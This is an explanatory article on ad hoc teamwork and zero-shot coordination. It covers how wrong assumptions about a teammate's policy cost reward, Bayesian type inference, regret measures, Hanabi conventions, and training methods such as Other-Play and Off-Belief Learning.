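# Ad hoc teamwork: how wrong assumptions about a teammate cause failure, and what Bayesian updating can do about it

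## What is ad hoc teamwork, and what must an agent assume about its teammate?

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that cooperates well with teammates it has never met and could not plan with beforehand. In this literature, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot or a program that plays a card game. The standard formulation comes from *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), in which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged other researchers to build an agent that could "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every team member can contribute.

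In their example, a cyclist falls in a park and several strangers run to help. Someone should call an ambulance, someone should check that the victim is breathing, and someone should look for a doctor, but none of the helpers knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and some of them share no language. They all want the same thing, but what each should do depends on what the others are about to do. Robots and software face the same problem when different groups develop them at different times. For example, rescue robots from several countries may arrive at one earthquake site, or a new program may have to work with an old one that nobody can change any more.

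Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define the problem by three assumptions. First, there is no prior coordination, so the team has not trained together or had a chance to assign roles, although the agent may know something general about the kind of teammate it will meet. Second, the designer controls only one agent, known as the ad hoc agent, ego agent or learner. It can influence its teammates only in ways their own behaviour already allows. Third, all players share an objective, though some may also have private aims that do not conflict with it. In practice, most researchers simplify further and give every player the same reward, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026).

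In most earlier research on teamwork, by contrast, one group designed the whole team and gave its members a shared protocol, called a "locker room agreement" in robot soccer. Exceptions include Brafman and Tennenholtz's 1996 study of a teacher agent paired with a learner that did not know the task, and Bowling and McCracken's 2005 work on robots that join an unfamiliar soccer team. But Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* that the early solutions tended to avoid much of the uncertainty by assuming either that all players followed pre-specified plans or that the agent already knew how its teammates behaved. Later researchers have mostly tried to do without these assumptions. By 2022, Mirsky and colleagues had found 464 papers containing the phrase "ad hoc teamwork".

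A neighbouring field, zero-shot coordination, developed around 2020. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes its pure form as a single meeting between separately trained agents that have no time to learn about each other, but whose designers have both prepared for this kind of meeting. Ad hoc teamwork usually gives the agent some time to watch its teammate and does not assume that the teammate's designer prepared for the meeting. The two fields have become harder to separate, and many recent papers, including *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), draw on both.

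### Four test games

Much of the experimental evidence comes from four games. In pursuit, also known as predator-prey, four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey in as few steps as possible. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) uses a grid whose opposite edges connect. All agents move at once and can see each other's positions. The ad hoc agent plays one predator and has to work out which side of the prey the other three will leave open.

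In level-based foraging, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used to test their method, players move around a grid to collect food. Every player and food item has a level, and a group of up to four players next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. A player who waits beside an item above its own level therefore wastes time unless a teammate with a high enough level joins it.

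Overcooked is a video game about a shared kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version that researchers now use. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, move the soup to a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. In one of the kitchens the cooks constantly bump into each other, and in another neither can finish a soup alone.

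Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players work together to build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The only legal way to talk is to give a hint, which points out all of one teammate's cards of a single colour or rank and uses one of eight shared tokens. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) show in *The Hanabi Challenge* that even with the tokens a team can win back, there are too few hints to describe every card it needs, so good players also draw inferences from a partner's choice of hint.

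### Policies, best responses and conventions

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history of play. Because it depends on the whole history, not just the current position, a policy can include reacting to a partner or learning from one. J(π, σ) is the team's expected total reward when the agent follows policy π and its teammate follows policy σ. A best response to σ is a policy π that maximizes J(π, σ), so which policy is best for the agent depends on its teammate's policy.

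Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and earn a point if they choose the same one. The best response to someone who always pulls lever 4 is to pull lever 4. If both players have this habit, it is a convention, an arbitrary way of acting that is useful only because the partner shares it. Driving on the left is another. Carroll and colleagues mention a stranger convention in the card game Hanabi, where agents that had learned the game together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

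Conventions like these come from self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself. The learning program controls both players and improves them together, so it can settle on lever 4 and score perfectly. Cross-play pairs the agent with a partner trained in a separate run or by a different method, and that partner may have settled on lever 7.

### Why a plan contains a prediction

The agent controls only one of the two arguments of J(π, σ). The value of pulling lever 4 equals the probability that the partner pulls lever 4, so the agent cannot rank its options without some belief about the partner, accurate or not. It can act without one by pulling a lever at random, but this earns 0.1 on average whatever the partner does, while a correct prediction earns 1.

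Bard and colleagues explain that in chess and other two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can compute an equilibrium policy (a policy from a set in which no player gains by deviating alone). Any such policy has a worst-case guarantee against every opponent. Cooperative games have no comparable guarantee, because two players can each follow a good equilibrium policy and still fail if their policies come from different equilibria.

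Some agents are explicitly designed around a prediction of what their teammate will do. One of the Overcooked agents that Carroll and colleagues tested computes the best joint plan for both cooks, takes its own first step, observes what its partner did, and plans again. Replanning accounts for the partner's last move, but every new plan is still based on the assumption that the partner will act near-optimally from then on. SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program, infers facts about its own cards from its partners' actions by assuming that they are all running SmartBot too. Bard and colleagues note that with other partners, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible value.

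Self-play makes the agent's prediction about its teammate harder to see. In training, the agent's partner is always a copy of itself, and the reward after each action depends on what the copy does next, so training reinforces whatever works with that copy. The designer never writes a forecast of the partner's behavior, and the finished policy need not output one, but its choices are only known to be good if the partner behaves as the copy did. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat an agent's score with itself as the score it "expects" to get with anyone. Training with a varied population of partners broadens the prediction but doesn't remove it, because the agent then acts as if its teammate came from that population.

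Even an agent that ignores its teammates makes an assumption about them. Barrett and colleagues' greedy predator heads for the nearest free cell beside the prey without regard to the other predators, which works as long as none of them is about to take that cell. Their teammate-aware predator leaves the closest cell to whichever predator is farthest away, and assumes that the others will move out of its way when necessary.

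They also propose a way to measure how good a prediction is. For each situation, take the true probabilities of the teammate's actions, T, the probabilities the agent predicts, P, and the uniform distribution, U, which treats all actions as equally likely. Where the prediction is at least as good as U, the score is

K = 1 − JS(T, P) / JS(T, U),

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A perfect prediction scores 1 and total ignorance scores 0. A separate formula gives negative values, down to −1, to predictions worse than ignorance, which is where an agent lands when it is confident and wrong. Averaged over situations and teammates, an agent that knew four hand-written predator policies, and met teammates that used them, scored 0.719 on a 5×5 grid and 0.360 on a 20×20 grid. When the teammates were instead 29 predators that students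 had written for a class, the same four policies gave a score of only 0.098 on the larger grid. That is still slightly better than knowing nothing.

### Types and Bayes' rule

An agent can keep several candidate predictions of how its teammate will behave, rather than relying on one, and use what the teammate does to decide among them. Each candidate, called a type, is a complete policy that the teammate might be following, such as "greedy predator" or "teammate-aware predator". The term comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who used it in 1967 for the private information that distinguishes one player from another in a game. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy interpret a type as the "programme" behind a player's behaviour. A programme can respond to history, so a type can describe a teammate who learns.

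Bayes' rule says how to move probability between the candidates. For a hypothesis h and an observation e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before the observation. P(e | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing e if h is true. P(h | e) is the posterior, the probability of h after seeing e. P(e) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

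A new housemate might be an early riser, who leaves before eight on nine workdays out of ten, or a late riser, who leaves before eight on three out of ten. At first, both seem equally likely. On Monday she leaves before eight. The early-riser hypothesis gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the late-riser hypothesis gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the posterior probability that she is an early riser is 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%. If she leaves before eight again on Tuesday, it rises to 90%. If she then leaves at nine on Wednesday, it drops to 56%, because early risers rarely leave that late and late risers usually do. The people she lives with can use these probabilities to plan their mornings. But Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses on the list, and this list doesn't include a housemate who works alternating shifts.

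The likelihood of a teammate's type is calculated the same way, by multiplying the probabilities, under that type, of each action the teammate took. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use this calculation as the basis for a general model of such games, called the stochastic Bayesian game, and an algorithm called HBA.

### How researchers score an ad hoc agent

A team's score does not show how much any one member contributed, so Stone and colleagues proposed a substitution test. An evaluator samples a task, then draws a team at random from a pool of possible teammates, keeping only teams whose expected score on that task reaches a set minimum. The evaluator replaces one randomly chosen member with the ad hoc agent and records the score, then does the same with a rival agent in the same place. After many repetitions, the agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and set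 of tasks.

The test sets a minimum score because no agent can make a hopeless team succeed, and including such teams mostly adds noise. Barrett and colleagues applied this kind of filter to one class of 41 student-written predators and kept the 12 best, all of which could catch the prey on a 5×5 grid in under 15 steps on average. The result also depends on how much the agent is allowed to see of its teammates beforehand. For Hanabi, Bard and colleagues recommend showing the agent ten games that the teammates played among themselves, letting it play one game with them, and wiping its memory before the next trial.

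Current practice is close to this. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for running such experiments, defines the objective as the average of J(π, σ) over teammates σ that the agent did not meet in training. A plain average has a flaw, though, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, set out to correct: teammates differ in ability, and a low score may reflect a weak teammate and not a bad ad hoc agent. Their remedy compares the agent's score with what a best response would earn with the same teammate. In the form that *JaxAHT* uses, the normalised return is

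J(π, σ) / J(BR(σ), σ),

where BR(σ) is the best response to σ. The choice can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented Overcooked agents, each paired with a strong teammate and a weak one:

| | With strong teammate (best response earns 200) | With weak teammate (best response earns 40) | Mean return | Mean normalised return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 180 | 0 | 90 | 0.45 |
| Agent B | 120 | 40 | 80 | 0.80 |

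Agent A wins on the plain average because the strong teammate dominates it, even though A fails completely with the weak one.

Normalising does not help if the pool of teammates is too uniform. Two teammates can look quite different and still call for the same response, so Wang and colleagues select test partners whose best responses differ from one another. Nobody can compute exact best responses in games of this size, so *JaxAHT* estimates the denominator for most of its test partners. It trains a new agent with each teammate separately, tries each of these agents with every teammate, and takes the highest score for that teammate. Some ad hoc agents score higher than these estimates. The suggested explanation is that training with many partners teaches an agent skills that are hard to learn from one difficult partner alone. For the benchmark comparison, *JaxAHT* raises the estimates to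 the best score any agent reached with each teammate. A normalised return of 1 in those results therefore means matching the best partner found so far, which may still fall short of the true best response.

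## How does a wrong assumption about a teammate turn into lost reward?

An agent that is wrong about its teammate picks a best response to a player who isn't there. If it assumes the policy σ̂ and the teammate really follows σ, the mistake costs

loss = J(BR(σ), σ) − J(BR(σ̂), σ).

The first term is the most that any agent could earn with this teammate, and the second is what the mistaken agent earns with them. The loss is never negative, and it is zero if the response to the assumed teammate works equally well with the real one. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) calls this gap "cooperative regret" and defines it for any policy the agent might follow. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses the same gap to judge agents, but suggests using the worst raw score where a low score is unacceptable, as in surgery. The two measures can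 disagree. For example, an agent that scores 5 with a teammate with whom no agent can score more than 5 has a low score but no loss.

In the basic failure, an agent loses reward because it plays the best response to a policy its teammate isn't following. The failure gets worse if the agent also misreads what its teammate's actions mean, if early mistakes lead to situations neither player has seen before, or if the teammate is wrong about the agent too.

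### The best response to the wrong policy

Suppose two players each choose a left door, L, or a right door, R, at the same time and without communicating. The team earns 1 if they match and nothing if they don't. The agent also has a safe option that earns 0.6 whatever its teammate does. The teammate is one of two types: type A picks L with probability 0.9, and type B picks L with probability 0.2. The agent's average reward per round is then:

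| Agent's choice | With type A | With type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Safe option | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that is certain its teammate is type B picks R and expects 0.8 a round. If the teammate is really type A, the agent earns 0.1. The best response would have earned 0.9, so the agent loses 0.8 a round. Over 100 rounds the team collects about 10 points, when it could have averaged 90 or taken a guaranteed 60. The opposite mistake, assuming type A when the teammate is type B, loses 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 a round.

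The lost reward differs from the gap between what the agent expected and what it got. Here that gap is 0.7, because the agent expected 0.8 and got 0.1. An agent can also lose reward when there is no gap. If it believes that its teammate picks doors at random, it expects 0.5 from either door, so it takes the safe option and earns exactly the 0.6 it expected. With a type A teammate it still gives up 0.3 a round, and the agent cannot tell this from its rewards.

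### Misread signals

In the door game, the agent needs a model of its teammate only to predict what the teammate will do next. In Hanabi it also needs one to interpret what the teammate has already done, because its beliefs about its own hidden cards depend partly on its partner's hints. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, write this inference as an application of Bayes' rule. Leaving out the terms for other observations, it is

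P(my cards | hint) ∝ P(my cards) × P(hint | my cards, partner's policy),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor depends on the policy the agent attributes to its partner. If that policy is wrong, the agent ends up with a wrong belief about its own cards, even though it heard the hint correctly and did the arithmetic correctly.

Suppose a two-player game of Hanabi has just begun, no cards are on the table, and the agent sees no green cards in its partner's hand. The partner says "green" and points to the agent's second card. Hanabi has ten green cards: three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Only a 1 is playable now, so based only on the hint's literal content, the card is playable with probability 3/10. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of information "grounded", because the card is green whatever the partner's reasons for pointing to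 it.

The probabilities change if the partner follows a convention. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) describes a common one, "playable now", in which a hint about a single card means the card can be played immediately. A partner who follows it would never give this hint about a green 2, 3, 4 or 5, so those cards have zero likelihood and the probability of a 1 rises from 30% to 100%. The agent should then play the card.

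Bard and colleagues found a different convention in one of their trained agents, which used colour hints to signal that its teammate's fourth card was probably safe to discard. If the partner giving the hint chooses it by looking only at the fourth card, "green" is equally likely whatever the rank of the green card, so the probability that the green card is playable stays at 30%. The agent receiving the hint should then discard its fourth card.

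If the partner means "discard your fourth card" and the agent hears "play the green one", the agent plays the green card, certain that it will succeed, and fails seven times out of ten. Each failure loses the team the card and one of its three lives, and the agent also misses the partner's actual message. If the agent instead mistakes a hint to play for a hint to discard, it keeps a playable card in its hand and throws away another that may have been useful.

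*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure between two language models playing a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. The yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a useless second yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1, and a playable red 1, which no hint had touched. Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1", which pointed to both cards. It reasoned that GPT-5.2 already knew the yellow card was a 1, so it would learn that the red card was also a 1 and play it. But GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner only points to cards worth playing, a rule that human players call the good touch principle. It concluded that both cards were playable, played the yellow one and lost the game with a score of zero.

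People seem to have the same problem with artificial partners. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates how often the cards played in a large set of Hanabi games should have failed, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. When human pairs played cards that no hint had pointed to, the predicted failure rate was 68.5% but the actual rate was 22.3%, so the players were clearly getting information from their partners beyond the literal hints. When people played such cards with an AI partner, they failed more often than predicted, at a rate of 84.3% instead of 72.2%.

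This fits the idea that people were responding to signals the AI never sent, but Fukushima and colleagues caution that a negative gap alone can't establish a misreading. The human pairs were also different people, from an online community that publishes its conventions. Two participants made more than half of the human plays with AI partners.

A comparison between three AI partners, assigned at random for each game, is more convincing. The cards people chose to play had about the same literal risk with each partner, between 38% and 41%. But 34.4% of these plays failed with Outer, a program that gives informative hints without reasoning about intentions, compared with 14.4% with Full, which chooses hints to get the human to take a particular action. The difference also appeared when the same participants' games with each were compared. People apparently read hints as suggestions to play, an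 assumption that fit Full well but Outer poorly.

An agent can protect itself by reading every hint literally, and Hu and colleagues designed off-belief learning partly to produce agents that do so. Reading hints literally is a bit like taking the safe option in the door game. It avoids the damage from a wrong convention but gives up any reward a shared one would have added, which matters when hints are scarce.

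### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

A mistake in the door game loses only that round's reward, because each round starts afresh. In most other games, a mistake also changes what happens next. If the agent misreads the hint above and the green card turns out to be the 5, the team can no longer complete the green stack, because there is no other green 5. Bard and colleagues give the example of a team that has lost both green 2s and so can never play the green 3, 4 or 5 either, which loses it four points. The team can't recover those points even if the agent later works out which convention its partner is using.

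Early mistakes can also lead the players into situations they don't know how to play. An agent trained by self-play has practised in the situations that two copies of it tend to reach, and a partner who plays differently can quickly take it outside them. In *ROTATE*, Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case, a teammate who plays competently in the situations it would reach with its ideal partner (its best response) and badly everywhere else. This teammate looks excellent when tested with that partner from the start of the game, but it earns little with any partner who strays from the ideal path.

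They want to keep such teammates out of training because they expect real teammates to act in good faith. But a teammate acting in good faith could plausibly have the same weakness because its own training never covered situations outside the usual course of play. This is also why they measure regret from every situation that comes up in training, not just from the start of the game.

SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program, assumes that all players are running SmartBot. When Bard and colleagues paired it with agents that had learned the game by self-play, it crashed in every game because its partners made moves that it assumed no player would make. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the teams then scored zero.

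An example with invented numbers shows how much compounding can matter. Suppose a game lasts 100 steps and gives 1 point per step, and the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If a mistake loses only that step's point, the team loses 1 point on average. If the first mistake stops the team from earning any more points, the team loses about 37 on average. Most real games are somewhere in between, since players can often recover. But a small error rate measured in familiar situations is a poor guide to the final score unless we also know what happens after an error.

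### Two mistaken players

The teammate may also be acting on a wrong assumption about the agent. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives the simplest case, a matching game like the one with ten levers but with only two actions, a and b. Each player earns 1 if their actions match. One player has learned by self-play to choose a and the other to choose b, so they earn nothing.

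Either player could have fixed this alone by switching. If both notice the problem and switch, they fail to coordinate again. The loss formula gives each player a loss of 1 in this game, although the team has lost the reward from only a single match. The formula measures what one player could have gained with the other's policy held fixed, so it can't divide the blame between them.

Hayler and colleagues tested mutual error in a game with a safe option, much like the door game. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. The team gains 10 points if her partner Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either convention, "on means cat" or "on means dog", would earn the full 10 points if both players knew which one to use.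 Players who have not agreed on a convention should remove the wall for a guaranteed 5 points.

In one of the failed games, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer one convention over the other. It chose "on means cat" anyway, to try for the 10 points. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the "natural convention" was "on means dog". Alice wrongly predicted how Bob would read the light, and Bob wrongly predicted what Alice meant by it. Either player could have prevented the failure by predicting the other correctly, Alice by reversing its signal or Bob by reversing its guess.

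The models did worse when Hayler and colleagues also told them that they were playing with an identical copy of themselves. This might have helped them settle on whichever convention they found natural, but believing that a partner thinks the same way is not much use to a player that can't predict its own choices. GPT-5.2 had previously removed the wall in about 75% of cases. It now did so in about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light carried no information.

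### When a wrong model does no harm

A wrong prediction about a teammate loses reward only when it changes the agent's action. In the door game, if the agent believes that its teammate will pick L with probability p, its best choice is L when p is above 0.6, R when p is below 0.4, and the safe option in between. Suppose the teammate is type A, so the true probability is 0.9. An agent that estimates 0.65 still picks L and loses nothing. An agent that estimates 0.55 takes the safe option and loses 0.3 a round, and one that estimates 0.2 picks R and loses 0.8 a round.

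A general measure of prediction quality, such as the score K that Barrett and colleagues use, therefore can't be converted directly into lost reward. In a single round, the loss does have an upper limit. If the agent's probability is wrong by d, its estimate of each option's value is wrong by at most d, so its choice can be at most 2d worse than the best one. Over many steps, the limit is much looser, for the reasons given above.

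A wrong assumption is most clearly harmless when the same action is best with every plausible teammate. If the safe option in the door game gave a reward of 0.95, the agent should take it with type A, type B or any mixture of the two. The same is true of a task with only one sensible way to do it.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, give an example in which an agent succeeds even though all its hypotheses are false. The agent only has to match its teammate's action once. The teammate alternates L, R, L, R, while the agent considers two types, one that always plays R and one that repeats L, R, R. Each type is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict R on the second step, so the agent finishes by then whichever type it believes. With other false hypotheses, the agent can fail to finish the same task no matter how long it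 continues.

They also prove a general version. Suppose the false types can't trap the agent in an endless loop, the agent picks only actions it might also have picked if it had known the truth, and its only goal is to complete the task, however long that takes. Then it is exactly as likely to complete the task as an agent that does know the truth. The types can make any number of wrong predictions, as long as these don't affect the agent's actions.

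In some games, no action works with every possible teammate. Wang and colleagues mention one in which two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they fetch different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. Whatever the agent does in a single round, it has a positive loss with at least one of them. If it tosses a coin to choose, it has a 50% chance of failing, whichever teammate it has.

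### Why shared goals and individual skill are not enough

Teammates with the same goal have no reason to sabotage each other, but they can still fail by following different, equally good plans. In the matching game, both players want to match, but neither has a reason to prefer a to b. They also lack the worst-case guarantee that an equilibrium policy gives in chess. MacQueen and Wright define a strategy's vulnerability as the most its score can fall when new players replace the ones it trained with. If a player has learned to choose a and the new partner chooses b, the score falls from 1 to 0, which is the entire reward.

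Trying harder to maximise the shared reward can reduce it. Hu and colleagues change their game of ten levers so that one lever pays 0.9 for a match and the other nine still pay 1. Strangers who go for the higher reward must pick among nine identical levers, and they earn 0.11 on average. Only the 0.9 lever stands out, so two players who recognise this problem can both choose it and earn 0.9. Agents trained by self-play never choose it, because a player and its copy can always agree on a lever that pays 1.

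Individual skill doesn't solve the problem either, partly because skilled play with a familiar partner often depends on that partner. Fukushima and colleagues compared five levels of agents made by off-belief learning. Agents at the lowest level read their partner's actions almost literally, and agents at each higher level read more into them. When playing with copies of themselves, agents at the lowest level chose cards with an average literal failure risk of 7.8%, and 6.3% of these plays failed. Agents at the highest level chose cards with a literal risk of 24.1%, but only 2.4% of their plays failed, because their partners' hints meant what they took them to mean. With a partner whose hints meant something else, the same plays could easily fail at the literal rate or more often.

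General ability also poorly predicted how well models played the cat-and-dog game. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy and removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of the animal. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2.

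The models that failed could find the right move. When Hayler and colleagues added a short instruction to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed, the models consistently removed the wall. Without that instruction, they had acted as if the partner already shared their convention.

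## How much do agents lose with unfamiliar partners, and can training prevent it?

Agents trained by self-play often lose more than half their score, and sometimes nearly all of it, with a partner from a separate training run. Two training methods, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning, prevent much of this loss when both partners were trained with the same method. They help less when the partner is a person or a program with its own conventions.

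### Early measurements

In 2019, Bard and colleagues paired Hanabi agents that had never played together. They trained 50 two-player agents by self-play in separate runs and kept the ten best. They added the best agent trained with Rainbow, a different learning algorithm, and had every pair play 1,000 games. Each agent averaged at least 20 of the 25 points with a copy of itself. Scores dropped sharply when different agents played together, and some agents scored close to zero with every partner except a copy of themselves. A team that loses all three lives scores zero in these tests, so a few misread hints can lose it all its points. Scores dropped similarly in four-player teams of one agent and three copies of another.

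Separate runs of Rainbow, however, learned nearly the same strategy, mostly hinting ranks to show that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Rainbow remembers only the last action, so it has few conventions to learn. Rainbow's best agent averaged 20.64 points when paired with itself, compared with 22.73 for the other algorithm, though Rainbow had far less training.

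In the 2020 Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, then the strongest self-play method for Hanabi, using four network designs and three runs of each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one pair, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

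The gap depends on how much the training runs differ. Hu and colleagues picked one self-play agent for its compatibility, and it still averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training.

In 2023, MacQueen and Wright reduced the problem to a very small version of Hanabi. Chance deals A or B with equal probability, and only player 1 sees which. Player 1 sends one of two signals, and then players 2 and 3 each choose a or b. Everyone earns 1 if both choices match the deal, and 0 otherwise. The first signal can mean A or B, and under either convention the players always earn 1 if all three share it.

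MacQueen and Wright ran self-play from 30 random starting points, and the runs split between two conventions. In the worst mixed team, a player's score fell by about 1, the entire reward. If half the runs used each convention, three players from three random runs would all share a convention only a quarter of the time and average 0.25. Two players who ignored the signal and always chose *a* would average 0.5.

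Self-play does less damage in some games. When MacQueen and Wright used similar training in a simplified three-player poker game, replacing a player's opponents with ones from other training runs lowered that player's score by less than 0.06 points. They explain this by showing that, at least for the strategies self-play finds, the game is close to a set of two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium policy therefore keeps much of the protection it gives in chess. Their small Hanabi game lacks this structure.

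In 2019, Carroll and colleagues measured how much agents lose with human partners in the game Overcooked. They recorded people playing together in five kitchens and used the recordings to train two imitation models. One served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human stand-in they did much worse than an agent that had trained with the first imitation model. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker.

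Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, later questioned what these Overcooked results measure. They found that agents fail with new partners in the original game largely because the partners lead them into situations their training didn't cover, more than because their conventions clash. These agents mainly need more varied practice, so the original game is a poor test of whether a method can prevent arbitrary conventions.

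### Other-Play: shuffling the labels

In Hanabi, a convention like "red means play your second card" gives one colour a special meaning, although the rules treat all five colours as interchangeable. Swapping red and blue everywhere doesn't change the game. Such a relabelling is called a symmetry, and the five colours have 120 of them, including the one that leaves every colour as it is.

Other-Play is self-play with random relabelling. It looks for the policy π that maximises

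E[J(π, φ(π))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, with all symmetries equally likely, and φ(π) is the same policy with its labels changed to match. In practice, each player gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training game, so a card that one player sees as red may look blue to the other. If an agent says "red" to mean "play your second card", its partner may hear "blue" and do something else. The convention stops earning points, so training does not reinforce it. Conventions about rank can survive, because ranks are not interchangeable: a 1 always has to be played before a 2.

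Hu and colleagues also prove that the objective equals the score of two players who each relabel the policy independently at random. This holds because relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so only the difference between their labels matters. Strangers who cannot agree on labels also choose them independently. Other-Play agents therefore learn to pull the single 0.9 lever in the lever game.

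In Hanabi, adding Other-Play to SAD raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Training the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable, without Other-Play, raised the cross-play score to 17.65, perhaps because it pushed them to rely on the literal content of hints. Combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with the self-play agent that had scored 20.99 in cross-play, in random order. Both agents played the same 20 decks, each time with a different person. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the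 decks and worse on three. Teams in this test kept their points after losing all their lives, so the averages are higher than they would be under the scoring used in the other experiments here.

This was a small test, but it also shows that cross-play can be a poor predictor of how well an agent plays with people. The self-play agent played well with other self-play agents, but its score fell by more than half with human partners.

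Other-Play needs a designer to list the game's symmetries, and it blocks only conventions that depend on them. The convention "any colour hint means play your fifth card" works equally well however the colours are shuffled, so Other-Play doesn't block it. One of the Other-Play agents learned almost exactly this convention. Most of the others signalled playable cards by rank, so that agent was the worst partner in its group.

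Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) prove in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this weakness is general. Several incompatible policies can all maximise the Other-Play objective, and the method gives separate designers no consistent way to choose between them. Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule and prove that it solves the formal problem. But the rule is arbitrary, and researchers developed zero-shot coordination to avoid arbitrary choices. The team concludes that the formal problem does not capture the field's goal.

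### Off-Belief Learning: fixing what past actions mean

In ordinary self-play, an agent interprets its partner's past actions using the same policy that it is learning. If a hint happens to precede a useful action a few times, both players can start to treat the hint as a signal for that action. Off-Belief Learning breaks this feedback loop by having the agent interpret all past actions as if a fixed policy, π₀, had produced them. But the agent plans as if everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on.

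Leaving out some notation, the value of action a after the agent has seen history h is

Q(a | h) = E[r(s, a) + V(s′)], with s drawn from P(s | h, π₀).

Here s is the full state of the game, including the hidden cards, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and V is the expected future reward if all players follow π₁. The agent uses π₀ only to work out which hidden cards are likely.

The starting policy, π₀, usually acts completely at random. A random player is equally likely to give a hint whatever the hidden cards are, as long as the hint is true. An agent using Bayes' rule therefore learns only what the hint literally says, and nothing from the partner's choice to give it. In the earlier green card example, the agent would keep its estimate of a 30% chance that the card is playable. It would still give helpful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them.

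Hu and colleagues use the original version of the cat-and-dog game, where Alice can also quit for 1 point, to show why an agent should treat a partner's past and future actions differently. One older method trains an agent to respond best to a random partner. This agent quits rather than remove the wall, because a random Bob would ignore what he saw. The Off-Belief Learning agent also ignores any meaning in Bob's past actions, but it expects him to use what he sees. It therefore removes the wall and earns 5 points, both with itself and with agents from other training runs. Self-play agents use the light, and gain 10 points if their conventions match or lose 10 if they don't.

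The method also produces exactly one policy for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, the values of the actions depend only on the beliefs, which π₀ determines. Those values determine the policy for that turn, which determines the values for the turn before it, and so on. Two designers who start from the same π₀ should therefore end up with compatible agents without consulting each other.

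The guarantee covers games in which players take turns. If players act at the same time, the designers have to impose an order on their moves, and the choice of order can change the resulting policy. Training is also only approximate in practice. When Hu and colleagues ran the method several times on the cat-and-dog game, the runs began to diverge.

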